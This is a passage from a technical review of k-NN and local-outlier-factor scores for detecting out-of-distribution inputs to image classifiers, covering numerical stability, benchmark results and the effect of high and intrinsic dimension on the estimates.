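Even if a program keeps the factor, rounding can erase the ranking. V_512 is smaller than the smallest positive number in double-precision arithmetic, about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so a program that computes it directly gets zero, divides by it, and returns infinity for every input. Powers of the distance can also round to zero, since 0.2^512 is about 10⁻³⁵⁸.

The solution is to compute log V_d as (d/2) log π − log Γ(d/2 + 1), using a library function that computes log Γ directly, and to do the rest of the calculation in logarithms. For d = 512, log V_d is −874, and an input whose 50th nearest neighbour is 0.5 away has a log density of about 1,222. Double precision can store this value easily, but the density itself, about 10^531, is far above the largest double-precision number.

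The kernel sum needs no such care when h(x) = r_k(x), because it always lies between 30 and 50,000.

### Classes of different spread

The k-NN estimate uses the width itself as the score, so it does not allow for some classes being more spread out than others, even though the term "adaptive width" suggests that it would.

Suppose the distance to the 50th neighbour is 0.2 for a typical truck image and 0.5 for a typical bird image. An out-of-distribution image lands near the trucks, with its 50th neighbour at distance 0.4. This is twice the typical distance for a truck, but the detector ranks the image as more familiar than a typical bird. Converting distances to densities only exaggerates the error, giving the out-of-distribution image a density about 10⁵⁰ times that of the bird.

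Wilkinghoff and Tan give a formula that shows how such differences can reduce AUROC. Take log r_k(x) as the score. Let μ be the amount by which the average OOD score exceeds the average ID score, and let v_in and v_out be the variances of the two sets of scores. Then, provided μ is positive,

AUROC ≥ μ² / (μ² + v_in + v_out)

If μ is 1 and both variances are 0.04, AUROC is at least 93%. If half the ID images are trucks and half are birds, with the typical distances above, the difference between the classes adds 0.21 to v_in, and the lower bound on AUROC falls to 78%. The bound is loose, so the actual AUROC may fall much less.

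One remedy is a separate threshold for each predicted class. Another is to change the score itself.

### The local outlier factor

*LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) introduced the local outlier factor (LOF) for data of uneven density. Its motivating example has a sparse cluster of 400 points, a dense cluster of 100, and two outliers, one of which lies just outside the dense cluster. If that outlier is closer to the dense cluster than the sparse cluster's points are to one another, a rule based on distance alone cannot flag it without also flagging points in the sparse cluster.

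LOF compares the density at a point with the density at its neighbours. Breunig and colleagues used it to find outliers within a single dataset. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2021), in *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis*, adapted it to a classifier with a separate reference set. With the k-distance of a training point y written r_k(y), the steps are:

1. For every training point y, find its k nearest neighbours among the other training points and store r_k(y).
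2. For a test input x, find its k nearest training points. The reachability distance from x to each neighbour y is the larger of ‖x − y‖ and r_k(y).
3. Average these k reachability distances and take the reciprocal. This is the local reachability density of x, or lrd(x). The same calculation gives lrd(y) for every training point, which one can store in advance.
4. Average lrd(y) over the k neighbours of x and divide by lrd(x). The result is LOF(x).

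*Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) writes the last two steps as

lrd(x) = k / Σ max(r_k(y), ‖x − y‖)

LOF(x) = Σ lrd(y) / (k · lrd(x))

where both sums run over the k neighbours y, assuming no ties. The maximum in step 2 smooths the result: all points well inside the neighbourhood of y get the same reachability distance to it, so small differences between them don't matter.

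The "density" in LOF is the reciprocal of an average distance, with no power of d. Breunig and colleagues prove that LOF is close to 1 for points deep inside a cluster with fairly uniform reachability distances, whatever the cluster's overall density. In the example above, using the 50th-neighbour distances as rough stand-ins for the averages gives a LOF of about 0.4/0.2 = 2 for the foreign image and about 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the typical bird, so LOF correctly ranks the foreign image as more outlying.

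However, LOF discards the absolute level of density. An input at the sparse edge of the data, where the nearest training images are about as isolated as the input itself, also gets a LOF near 1, although the k-NN distance would flag it. LOF also combines noisy density estimates at x and at its neighbours. Breunig and colleagues recommend a k of at least 10, because with fewer neighbours even uniformly distributed data can contain points with a LOF well above 1.

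### How LOF compares with k-NN distance

Sun and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10, using k = 50 for both. The network was one they had trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls embeddings of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. Averaged over their OOD datasets, the results were:

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LOF | 40.06% | 93.47% |
| k-NN distance | 11.07% | 97.93% |

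LOF ranked most pairs correctly, but at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images it accepted nearly four times as many OOD images. One possible reason is that contrastive training had already made the classes compact, so LOF had little to correct but still added noise. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their single test from 2022 used one ID dataset and does not establish how LOF would perform on a network whose classes differ widely in spread.

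Szyc and colleagues obtained better results for LOF, but they compared it with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from a class mean after allowing for the covariance of the features. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, AUROC was 92.4% for LOF and 90.5% for the Mahalanobis distance. LOF with cosine distance and a separate model for each class reached 93.2%. These scores combined several layers of the network, with weights tuned on OOD examples. The results support using neighbours instead of a Gaussian model, but they don't show that dividing by the neighbours' density helps, because the comparison did not include plain k-NN distance.

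The clearest evidence for LOF's intended advantage comes from recordings of machines. Wilkinghoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization*, looked for abnormal sounds using reference sets that held 990 recordings from one set of conditions and only 10 from another. They compared LOF with the distance to the nearest neighbour and with their own method, which divides the distance to each reference point by that point's distance to its nearest neighbour and then takes the smallest result. The figures below combine AUROC with a version of it restricted to low false-alarm rates, averaged over five embedding systems:

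| Score | Well-sampled conditions | Sparse conditions | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 65.0% | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| LOF | 59.5% | 58.6% | 59.7% |
| Distance divided by local spacing | 61.0% | 60.8% | 61.5% |

LOF helped where the reference data were sparse and hurt where they were plentiful, leaving a small gain overall. The method of Wilkinghoff and colleagues did better in all three columns. They point out that LOF selects neighbours by raw distance before correcting for density, so it can select points from the dense region instead of a suitable neighbour from the sparse one. Their method corrects for density first. Both methods used a single neighbour to measure local density, well below the minimum that Breunig and colleagues recommend for LOF, so using more neighbours might have changed the comparison.

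Results on data without a trained classifier are mixed. Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, compared LOF with the k-th neighbour distance on six datasets that contained both normal points and anomalies. LOF had the higher AUROC on three of the four datasets with at least 500 dimensions, including 73% against 65% on one with 617. The k-th neighbour distance was one point higher on the fourth. It was also higher on both datasets with about 30 dimensions, with 98% against 81% on one of them.

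*Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (Bouman, 2023) is much broader, comparing 32 algorithms on 52 tabular datasets. The k-th neighbour distance significantly outperformed most of the others. A k-NN score also came first on the group of datasets with "local" anomalies, which lie in regions less dense than their surroundings and are the kind LOF was designed to detect. LOF can still beat k-NN on individual datasets. In *From Zero to Hero* (2026), it leads k-NN by 95.3% to 93.8% on the backdoor dataset but trails it by 88.9% to 99.1% on breastw.

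Plain k-NN distance is therefore the better starting point for a trained classifier. LOF is worth trying if the typical r_k(x) of held-out ID images differs greatly between classes, because LOF corrects for such differences.

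## How well do nearest-neighbour scores detect unfamiliar inputs in trained classifiers?

Published AUROCs for k-NN scores on a classifier's embeddings range from below 40% to above 99%. These tests all use much the same estimator, so most of the variation must come from the networks and the OOD inputs.

### Early tests on small networks

Bahri and colleagues ran one of the first broad tests. They used three fully connected layers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), and LeNet-5, a convolutional network, for colour images. At each layer, they measured the distance from the input to its nearest training embedding (k = 1) and divided it by the average of that distance over the training images to put all layers on a common scale. The score is the mean of these ratios over three or four layers, including the logits.

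They also trained with label smoothing, which softens the targets of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With ten classes and their smoothing of 0.1, the targets become 0.91 and 0.01. Earlier work had found that this draws embeddings of the same class together faster than embeddings of different classes. ID images should then have closer neighbours, while OOD images keep more of their distance. The table shows some of the AUROCs:

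| Training data | OOD data | k-NN, smoothed | k-NN, unsmoothed | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 99.7% | 96.9% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 96.0% | 98.0% | 35.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 | 85.5% | 72.2% | 82.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA (faces) | 78.0% | 76.4% | 57.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 59.8% | 57.3% | 63.3% |
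| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, mirrored | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 38.1% | 38.4% | 72.5% |

The k-NN score separates familiar from unfamiliar images very well when the two look nothing alike, as with clothing and digits. On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD case, it does slightly worse than softmax confidence. It ranks most house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10's own test images. A later section explains this reversal.

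A truck facing left is still a truck, so there is little reason to flag a mirrored photograph as unfamiliar, and every method in the comparison was close to chance on these images. The k-NN score reached 91.4% on mirrored digits, which are often no longer proper digits.

Label smoothing helped on most pairs. It added 13 points for the house-number network on CIFAR-10 photographs, but the gains for the CIFAR-10 network were all below 3 points.

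Averaging over layers can make detection worse. In a network that Bahri and colleagues trained to recognise smiling faces, the layer just before the logits alone scored 75.5% at detecting CIFAR-100 images, compared with 68.9% for the average over four layers and 56.5% for the logits alone. Most later work uses only the layer before the logits.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with ordinary training

A year later, Sun and colleagues tested the same pair of datasets using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Their k-NN distance separated house numbers from ID images with an AUROC of 95.5%, against 38.1% in the earlier test. Their network was much deeper, but they also used a single layer, k = 50 and embeddings scaled to length 1, so the improvement can't be attributed to the network alone.

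On the ResNet-18 with ordinary training, the k-NN distance had an average FPR95 of 29.15% over five OOD datasets, compared with 37.94% for the Mahalanobis distance and 57.67% for softmax confidence. (The k-NN figure is from the preprint. The conference version of the paper gives a different CIFAR-10 average.) The FPR95 of the k-NN distance also varied less across datasets, from 18.50% to 47.84%, while that of the Mahalanobis distance was 6.02% on one scene dataset and 83.50% on another.

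ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes and a larger network (ResNet-50), was a harder test. An important competing score here is Energy, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, log Σ exp(l_c). Unlike softmax confidence, it depends on how large the logits are as well as on their differences. In the cat–dog example, logits of 6 and 1 give an Energy score of about 6, while logits of −4 and −9 give about −4, so the second image scores as much less familiar.

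The FPR95 values for ordinary training were:

| OOD dataset | k-NN distance | Energy | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 10.90% | 53.72% | 68.00% |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 59.77% | 55.72% | 54.99% |
| SUN (scenes) | 68.88% | 59.26% | 70.83% |
| Places (scenes) | 78.15% | 64.92% | 73.99% |
| Average | 54.43% | 58.41% | 66.95% |

The average share of OOD images accepted favours k-NN only because of Textures. (Sun and colleagues report this average as 54.68% for k-NN, but their four entries average 54.43%.) On the other three datasets, the k-NN distance accepted an average of 68.9% of OOD images, compared with 60.0% for Energy and 66.6% for softmax confidence. Its average AUROC over all four datasets was 84.37%, also worse than Energy's 86.17%.

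On this network, the k-NN distance detected textures very well and anything else poorly. One plausible reason is that ImageNet photographs show objects against ordinary scenes, so a photograph of a kitchen or a beach shares many features with them, while a close-up of woven cloth shares few. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

Some of the apparent misses may also be due to errors in the OOD datasets. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark, compared 11 popular OOD datasets before and after cleaning. Cleaning lowered FPR95 on every dataset, and the average fell from 22.6% to 12.2%.

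### What training the network differently can do

Sun and colleagues found that supervised contrastive training, which makes the classes compact, cut average FPR95 from 29.15% to 11.07% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet the average fell to 38.47%, with most of the improvement on the datasets where k-NN had done badly. FPR95 fell from 59.77% to 30.18% on iNaturalist, to 48.99% on SUN and to 59.15% on Places. On Textures it rose slightly, to 15.55%.

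The contrastive loss may not account for all of the improvement in detection. The contrastive CIFAR-10 network trained for 500 epochs and the ordinary one for 100. On ImageNet, the contrastive network was also the better classifier, with 79.10% accuracy against 75.08%. Near-OOD images remained difficult to detect. With the contrastive CIFAR-10 network, the nearest-neighbour score still accepted 38.83% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 45.50% for a Mahalanobis score on the same embeddings.

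Changing the architecture had about as large an effect. Sun and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and its average FPR95 over the same four datasets was 38.02%. The order of difficulty also changed. iNaturalist, which had been hard for the ResNet-50, became easy, with an FPR95 of 7.30%, while the FPR95 on Textures rose to 39.91%. How hard an OOD dataset is for k-NN distance therefore depends on which features the network has learned.

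Demirel, Fumero and Locatello (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, give a broader view of how much the network matters. They used the same four OOD datasets with nine ImageNet networks. The average FPR95 of the k-NN distance was lowest for EVA, a large transformer, at 34.19%. Three of the designs came in two versions, one of them with extra training on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes:

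| Design | ImageNet only | With extra pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 47.40% | 77.23% |
| Swin | 53.79% | 51.34% |
| DeiT | 71.34% | 44.18% |

Extra pretraining made detection much better in one design and much worse in another. The k-NN distance beat softmax confidence on six of the nine networks. The exceptions were ConvNeXt and Swin with extra pretraining, and DeiT without it. It is hard to find a pattern in these results that would predict the outcome for another network.

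Contrastive training doesn't always help. CLIP is also trained with a contrastive objective, which matches images with their captions. In tests by Demirel and colleagues, the k-NN distance on CLIP's image features accepted 77.66% of OOD images. Supervised contrastive training makes each ImageNet class compact, but CLIP is trained without the class list, so its objective doesn't directly encourage this. That difference might explain the result, but the tests don't isolate it.

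Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, tested the triplet loss, which also acts on distances. It takes an image, a second image of the same class and a third of a different class, and penalises the network unless the first is closer to the second than to the third by some margin. They scored this network by the distance to the nearest training embedding and the cross-entropy network by its softmax output. Cross-entropy gave the most consistent AUROC for both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet, with five runs of each. This shows that training a network on distances doesn't guarantee that the distances will detect OOD inputs. Because each loss had its own score, the comparison doesn't show how well k-NN distance would have worked on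 the cross-entropy features.

Data augmentation is another option. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) lists AUROCs of 93.10% on near-OOD and 95.94% on far-OOD inputs for k-NN distance on a CIFAR-10 network trained with PixMix, which mixes training photographs with fractals and other patterns. Both figures are about five points above the softmax baseline that Zhang and colleagues reported for ordinarily trained networks.

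### Near-OOD inputs in the current benchmarks

In 2022 the main rival of k-NN distance was the Mahalanobis distance, and k-NN won comfortably. The newest results reverse that. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, compared 18 detectors on the ImageNet version of the OpenOOD benchmark in November 2026. The table gives AUROC for three of them, including MDS++, a Mahalanobis distance on embeddings of length 1:

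| Network | OOD inputs | k-NN distance | MDS++ | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | near | 68.56% | 74.71% | 76.02% |
| ResNet-50 | far | 90.30% | 95.13% | 85.23% |
| Swin-T | near | 71.40% | 78.92% | 76.75% |
| Swin-T | far | 89.24% | 93.67% | 86.30% |
| ViT-B/16 | near | 73.93% | 79.87% | 73.52% |
| ViT-B/16 | far | 90.71% | 93.29% | 86.04% |

MDS++ was better than k-NN distance in all six comparisons. On the ResNet-50, the older Mahalanobis score without rescaling had a far-OOD AUROC of only 74.10%, so its poor results in 2022 were probably due more to the lengths of the embeddings than to the Gaussian assumption. Softmax confidence was worse than k-NN distance on far-OOD inputs, but better on near-OOD inputs for two of the three networks. On the ResNet-50, k-NN distance ranked 17th of 18 detectors on near-OOD inputs.

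k-NN distance at least never failed badly. ASH, a method that removes or rescales part of the activations before scoring, was the best detector on the ResNet-50 for both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs, but its AUROC on Swin-T was below 50% for both. Someone who can't test a detector on their own network before using it may reasonably prefer k-NN distance for its better worst-case performance.

*COMBOOD* (2026) describes k-NN as the best post-hoc method (one applied to an already trained network) in OpenOOD's evaluation for both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. The ImageNet results above don't support that as a general claim.

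The performance of k-NN distance also varies between near-OOD datasets. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), its AUROC with Swin-T was 77.23% on NINCO but 61.06% on SSB-hard. The paper's average over all five OOD datasets is 79.57%, while Shin and Kim report 82.10% for what should be the same test. Their averages for softmax confidence agree to two decimals, so both groups presumably used the same network and images but ran k-NN differently. A difference of two or three points between two papers' k-NN results could therefore come from the setup alone, so it is weak evidence of anything else.

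Two other recent datasets show the same dependence on the type of input. One of them, *ICONIC-444* (2026), is a collection of 3.1 million images made for OOD research, with its OOD images sorted into near, far and extreme grades. The average AUROC of k-NN distance was 84.32% on the near grade, 92.47% on the far grade and 96.32% on the extreme grade. The standard deviation on the near grade was 11 points, so some near tests went much worse than the average.

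*Fi-ImageNet-1k* takes its OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set and is the hardest of the OOD datasets. Across 21 detectors, no combination of network and detector had an FPR95 below 64.4% on it. The strongest network's best FPR95 was 65.0%, compared with an average of 21.2% on other OOD datasets. A score from the Mahalanobis family was the best or within 2.3 points of the best for every network.

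### Scores that use the decision boundaries

The k-NN distance does not use the classifier's final layer. Two recent methods use that layer to measure how close an embedding is to being assigned to a different class.

For each class other than the predicted one, Demirel and colleagues find the closest point to the embedding on the boundary where the two classes' logits are equal. They then measure the angle between the embedding and that point, as seen from the mean of all the training embeddings. The score is the largest such angle, and a small value suggests an OOD input. This score had a lower average FPR95 than k-NN distance on all nine networks, and averaged 38.34% overall, against 52.43% for k-NN distance. The gap was under one point for EVA and 48 points for the pretrained ConvNeXt.

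Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, stay closer to nearest neighbours. In the simpler of their two versions, they find the nearest training embedding that the network assigns to each other class. They divide each distance by the distance from the input to the mean training embedding and average the results over the classes. OOD inputs should have lower scores, because they lie relatively close to other classes. The average AUROCs over four OOD datasets were:

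| ID dataset | k-NN distance | Counterfactual distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.07% | 91.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.90% | 97.05% |
| ImageNet-200 | 89.08% | 92.55% |

The table gives k-NN's average on CIFAR-10 as 89.24%, but the four entries average 93.07%. The more elaborate version, which builds an artificial embedding by copying features from the nearest real embedding, reached 93.50% on CIFAR-10, about the same as k-NN's 93.07%.

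Surprisingly, the counterfactual distance did better on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, while all eight other detectors did worse, as one would expect with ten times as many classes. Stoica and colleagues suggest that having more classes makes the score more accurate because there are more boundaries to measure. That may be right, but the advantage over k-NN shrank to 3.5 points on ImageNet-200, which has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100. It would be good for another group to reproduce the CIFAR-100 result before anyone relies on it.

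### Does a smooth kernel do better than a k-NN distance?

No published test appears to compare a smooth-kernel balloon estimate with plain k-NN distance on deep features. The 1.5% bound from the previous section suggests that such a test would show little difference in 512 dimensions.

The nearest thing to a test is in *MOOD*, the materials benchmark, which includes a Gaussian kernel estimate with one fixed bandwidth. Its networks predict a physical property of a crystal, such as its refractive index, so they are regression models without classes. The OOD inputs are crystals of a type missing from the training data, for instance nitrides or crystals with cubic symmetry. With five properties, four network designs and up to 15 types of shift, there are 264 settings. The average AUROCs were:

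| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, by cosine similarity | 53.1% |
| LOF | 52.6% |
| Gaussian kernel, fixed bandwidth | 51.8% |
| Mean distance to 20 neighbours | 51.2% |
| Mean distance to 50 neighbours | 50.8% |

All of these are close to chance, so they give little evidence of how the kernel and k-NN scores would rank where detection works. The highest cosine similarity gives the same ranking as the distance to the nearest neighbour, because the squared distance between vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine. The three neighbour scores are therefore equivalent to k-NN scores with k = 1, 20 and 50 (with averaging in the last two), and the kernel estimate falls within the range they cover.

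Scott's rule was also a poor way to choose the bandwidth for this purpose. It sets the width to the standard deviation of the data times n^(−1/(d+4)). With 10,000 examples and 64 dimensions, the smallest embedding size in the benchmark, the width is 0.87 standard deviations, so the kernel is almost as wide as the whole dataset and cannot follow its shape closely.

*MOOD* is more useful for finding out why detection fails, because for each setting it also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on embeddings labelled as ID or OOD. A real detector has no OOD labels, but the probe shows whether the embeddings contain the difference at all. For three of the five properties, the probe's average AUROC was between 49% and 50%. A better density estimate would not have helped there, because the embeddings contained nothing that a simple classifier could use. For refractive index and shear modulus,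 the probe averaged 60%, and in some settings it was almost perfect while the detectors stayed near chance.

The detectors did better on shifts that made the network's predictions less accurate. Among the settings where prediction error was higher on OOD crystals than on ID ones, the size of the increase explained 45% of the variation in the cosine score's AUROC. Some of the failures therefore occur on shifts that barely increase prediction error.

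### Features, inputs or estimator?

The ImageNet tests allow a rough comparison, since they share four OOD datasets. Each row below changes one thing and keeps the others fixed:

| What changes | What stays fixed | Lowest FPR95 | Highest FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD dataset | ResNet-50 with ordinary training, k-NN distance | 10.90% | 78.15% |
| Network | k-NN distance, average of four datasets | 34.19% | 77.23% |
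| Score | ResNet-50 with ordinary training, average of four datasets | 43.63% | 83.29% |

The first row comes from Sun and colleagues and the other two from Demirel and colleagues. The first range is wider partly because it compares single datasets, while the others compare averages. The top of the last range comes from one bad score, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, and without it the highest value is 66.95%. The k-NN distance gives 53.97% on this network, and a better choice of score would have lowered that by about 10 points.

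On some networks the choice of score matters far more. The Mahalanobis variant that was worst on the ResNet-50 had an FPR95 of 22.57% on CLIP, compared with 77.66% for k-NN distance. Five different scores came first on at least one of the nine ImageNet networks, and k-NN distance was not one of them. So another score is often much better than k-NN distance on a given network, but there is no reliable way to know which one without testing.

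Shin and Kim give some evidence that ordinary classifiers, too, keep information that k-NN distance misses. For each class, they select the 16 feature directions most active in its training images. They then measure how unusual an input is along the directions of its predicted class, relative to that class's normal variation. Adding this measurement to the k-NN score raised near-OOD AUROC by 4.7 to 6.8 points on the three networks in the table above. The embeddings were the same, and neither the measurement nor its weight used any OOD examples. When Shin and Kim tried 16 random directions with MDS++, they found no such benefit, so the gain depends on which directions are used.

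Choices within the nearest-neighbour family matter less. Averaging over the neighbours changed little on ImageNet, and the kernel in *MOOD* made no useful difference. Detection depends mainly on whether the network's features separate the particular OOD inputs from the training classes by enough to show up in an overall distance. A more refined balloon estimate can't make up for features that lack this separation.

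## How much training data does the estimate need in hundreds of dimensions?

The k-NN estimate is accurate only if the density is nearly constant inside the ball that reaches the k-th neighbour, so the ball has to be small. In hundreds of dimensions, no realistic amount of data makes it small.

Suppose the training data evenly fill a ball of radius R in d dimensions, with the test point at its centre. Volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the share of the data within distance r is (r/R)^d. A ball that holds k of the n points therefore has radius R(k/n)^(1/d). The bias of a kernel estimate grows with the square of its width, so the sample size affects it only through the factor (k/n)^(2/d). For k/n = 0.001, as in the running example, the values are:

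| Dimensions | Radius, as a share of R | Bias factor | Data needed to halve the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 2 times as much |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 32 times |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1,024 times |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 10¹⁵ times |
| 512 | 0.987 | 0.97 | 2²⁵⁶, or 10⁷⁷, times |

In 512 dimensions, a ball containing one thousandth of the data has almost the same radius as a ball containing all of it. Reducing k hardly helps. Even with k = 1, the radius is still 0.96 times that of the ball containing all the data, while the noise, by the 1/√k rule, rises from 14% of the density to 100%.

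The factor is not itself the bias. The bias formula assumes a small width, so it no longer applies when the factor is near 1. The estimate is then an average over most of the region the data occupy, and it cannot show where in that region the density is high or low.

*How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2024) does a similar calculation for 50,000 points in a 2,048-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube that holds 10 of the points needs sides of at least 0.9958, because 0.9958^2048 is about 10/50,000. This is the best case, in which the test point is at the centre.

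Both calculations assume evenly spread data, although a classifier's embeddings form clusters. Clustering makes the ball smaller, since it only has to span part of one class, but the ball still isn't small relative to that class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so if all 50 neighbours come from one class, k/n is 0.01 and the bias factor is 0.98. Only a lower dimension would change this factor substantially.

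### What the theorems guarantee

Four published theorems might seem to show that the k-NN score works, or fails, at these sample sizes. None of them settles the question.

Bahri and colleagues define an OOD input as one where the ID density is exactly zero. They prove that, for a particular threshold on r_k(x), the detector flags every such input, and every input it flags has an ID density below some cutoff λ. This holds with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

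k ≥ 2⁸ · (log(2/δ))² · d · log n

For δ = 0.05, the running example would need a k of about 19 million, nearly 400 times the number of training images. Meeting the condition with k at a thousandth of the sample would require about 44 billion images. Much of this requirement comes from the condition's large constant, which a sharper proof might reduce. The required k grows only in proportion to d, and even in ten dimensions it would be 377,000.

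The number of dimensions does more damage to the cutoff. If the density changes by at most C per unit of distance, the cutoff is

λ = 5 · C^(d/(d+1)) · (k / (n V_d))^(1/(d+1))

For example, suppose the density falls linearly from a peak at the centre of a ball to zero at its edge, and k/n is 0.001, ignoring the condition on k. In one dimension, the cutoff λ is 11% of the peak density, so the guarantee is useful. λ already exceeds the peak in five dimensions, and in 512 it is nearly five times the peak, so the detector could flag every ID image without violating the theorem.

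A detector only needs to rank inputs correctly. Bahri and colleagues also prove that k-NN distances correctly rank two inputs whose densities differ by more than a certain gap. That gap includes a term proportional to (k/n)^(1/d), which is 0.987 in the running example, so it has barely shrunk from 1. The theorem has the same condition on k, which their own experiments, with k = 1, did not meet.

Sun and colleagues' theorem equates the k-NN rule with a rule based on the same density estimate. The theorem requires no minimum sample size, so it would hold even for 100 training images. But the density-based rule only estimates the Bayes rule, which makes the fewest errors when the densities are known, and the theorem does not bound the difference between the two.

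Ghosal and colleagues address the effect of dimension directly. They divide the embedding space into a region where the true ID density is above some level and a region where it is below. Let Δ be the difference between the average true densities of the two regions, and Δ̂ the same difference for the k-NN estimate. They prove that

Δ̂ ≥ Δ − O((k/n)^(1/d) + k^(−1/2))

The first error term rises towards 1 as dimensions are added, so the lower bound on Δ̂ gets weaker. A weak lower bound is compatible with a large Δ̂, so it doesn't support the conclusion of Ghosal and colleagues that Δ̂ is then likely to go to zero, leaving ID and OOD inputs indistinguishable. The bound also changes little over the range that matters in practice. For k/n = 0.001, the dimension term is 0.987 with 512 dimensions and 0.947 with 128.

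One experiment suggests that detection doesn't depend on an accurate density estimate. Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet embeddings and reduced k from 1,000 to 10. With ordinary training, average FPR95 was 54.32% with the subset and 54.43% with the full set. Because k and n fell by the same factor, the typical ball stayed about the same size and only the noise increased, from about 3% of the density to 32%. So noise didn't limit detection there. The experiment doesn't show whether a much smaller ball would have helped.

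### Intrinsic dimension

The arithmetic so far uses the number of coordinates in the embedding vector, which may be the wrong number. Points along a curled wire need three coordinates, but near any one point they vary in only one direction. If you double the radius of a small ball centred on the wire, it holds about twice as many points rather than eight times as many, so the wire's intrinsic dimension is 1.

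The same applies to embeddings on an m-dimensional surface in 512-dimensional space. The number of training points within a small distance r grows as r^m, so r_k(x) is about (k / (n V_m p))^(1/m), where p is now the density per unit of m-dimensional area. The bias factor becomes (k/n)^(2/m). The detector benefits without modification, because unused coordinates don't change the distances between points on the surface.

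Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, measured m with a method called TwoNN, which uses only the distances r_1 and r_2 from each point to its two nearest neighbours. If the density is constant out to the second neighbour, the first is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r_2. The chance that it lies within r_2/μ of the centre is therefore μ^(−m), so

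P(r_2/r_1 > μ) = μ^(−m)

In two dimensions, a quarter of the points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as the nearest, but in ten dimensions only about one point in a thousand does. TwoNN estimates the dimension m by finding the value that best fits the observed ratios of these two distances. Ansuini and colleagues tested TwoNN on artificial data in a 100,000-dimensional space and found no significant loss of accuracy from the extra coordinates.

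They then applied it to networks trained on ImageNet, at the last layer before the output. A more recent value comes from *Twins* (2026), which used TwoNN on SigLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The last column gives the bias factor for k/n = 0.001:

| Network | Length of embedding | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Bias factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2,048 | 12 | 0.32 |
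| SigLIP | 768 | 15 | 0.40 |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 18 | 0.46 |
| AlexNet | 4,096 | 25 | 0.58 |

*Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (2025) reports a still lower intrinsic dimension. In its ImageNetV2 experiment, which used a small network trained on images and their labels, the estimated intrinsic dimension of the image embeddings stayed near 8 as the output vector grew longer.

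If the dimension is 15, halving the bias factor takes 181 times as much data instead of 10⁷⁷ times. But the bias factor would still be 0.40, which is large enough for the k-NN estimate to blur much of the detail in the density.

The surfaces are also strongly curved. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the straight directions along which data vary most, and Ansuini and colleagues needed about 200 of them to capture 90% of the variance in the VGG-16 embeddings. TwoNN estimated a dimension of only 18 for the same layer. Neighbour distances can reflect this lower dimension only if the ball is small enough for the surface inside it to be nearly flat. TwoNN uses each point's two nearest neighbours, while a detector with k = 50 uses a larger ball, in which the effective dimension may differ.

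### How far can the measured values be trusted?

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the usual estimators don't track the true intrinsic dimension. They tested TwoNN and a related method on data of known dimension and found that both underestimate high dimensions, by more as the true dimension rises. Their main argument is that almost every layer of a neural network is a Lipschitz map, which can stretch distances by no more than a fixed factor and so cannot increase the intrinsic dimension, yet the estimates usually rise over the early layers before falling in the later ones. Estimates that were too low by a constant amount would not rise where the true dimension cannot.

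The objection is serious for anyone comparing layers, but it matters less for the k-NN score. The formal definition of intrinsic dimension concerns balls whose radius shrinks to zero. A detector with 50,000 points never uses such balls, and its score depends on how fast the number of neighbours grows at the distances it does use. In Schulte and Rügamer's treatment of language models, for example, a finite vocabulary allows only countably many inputs, so the embeddings have an intrinsic dimension of exactly zero, whatever the distances between them.

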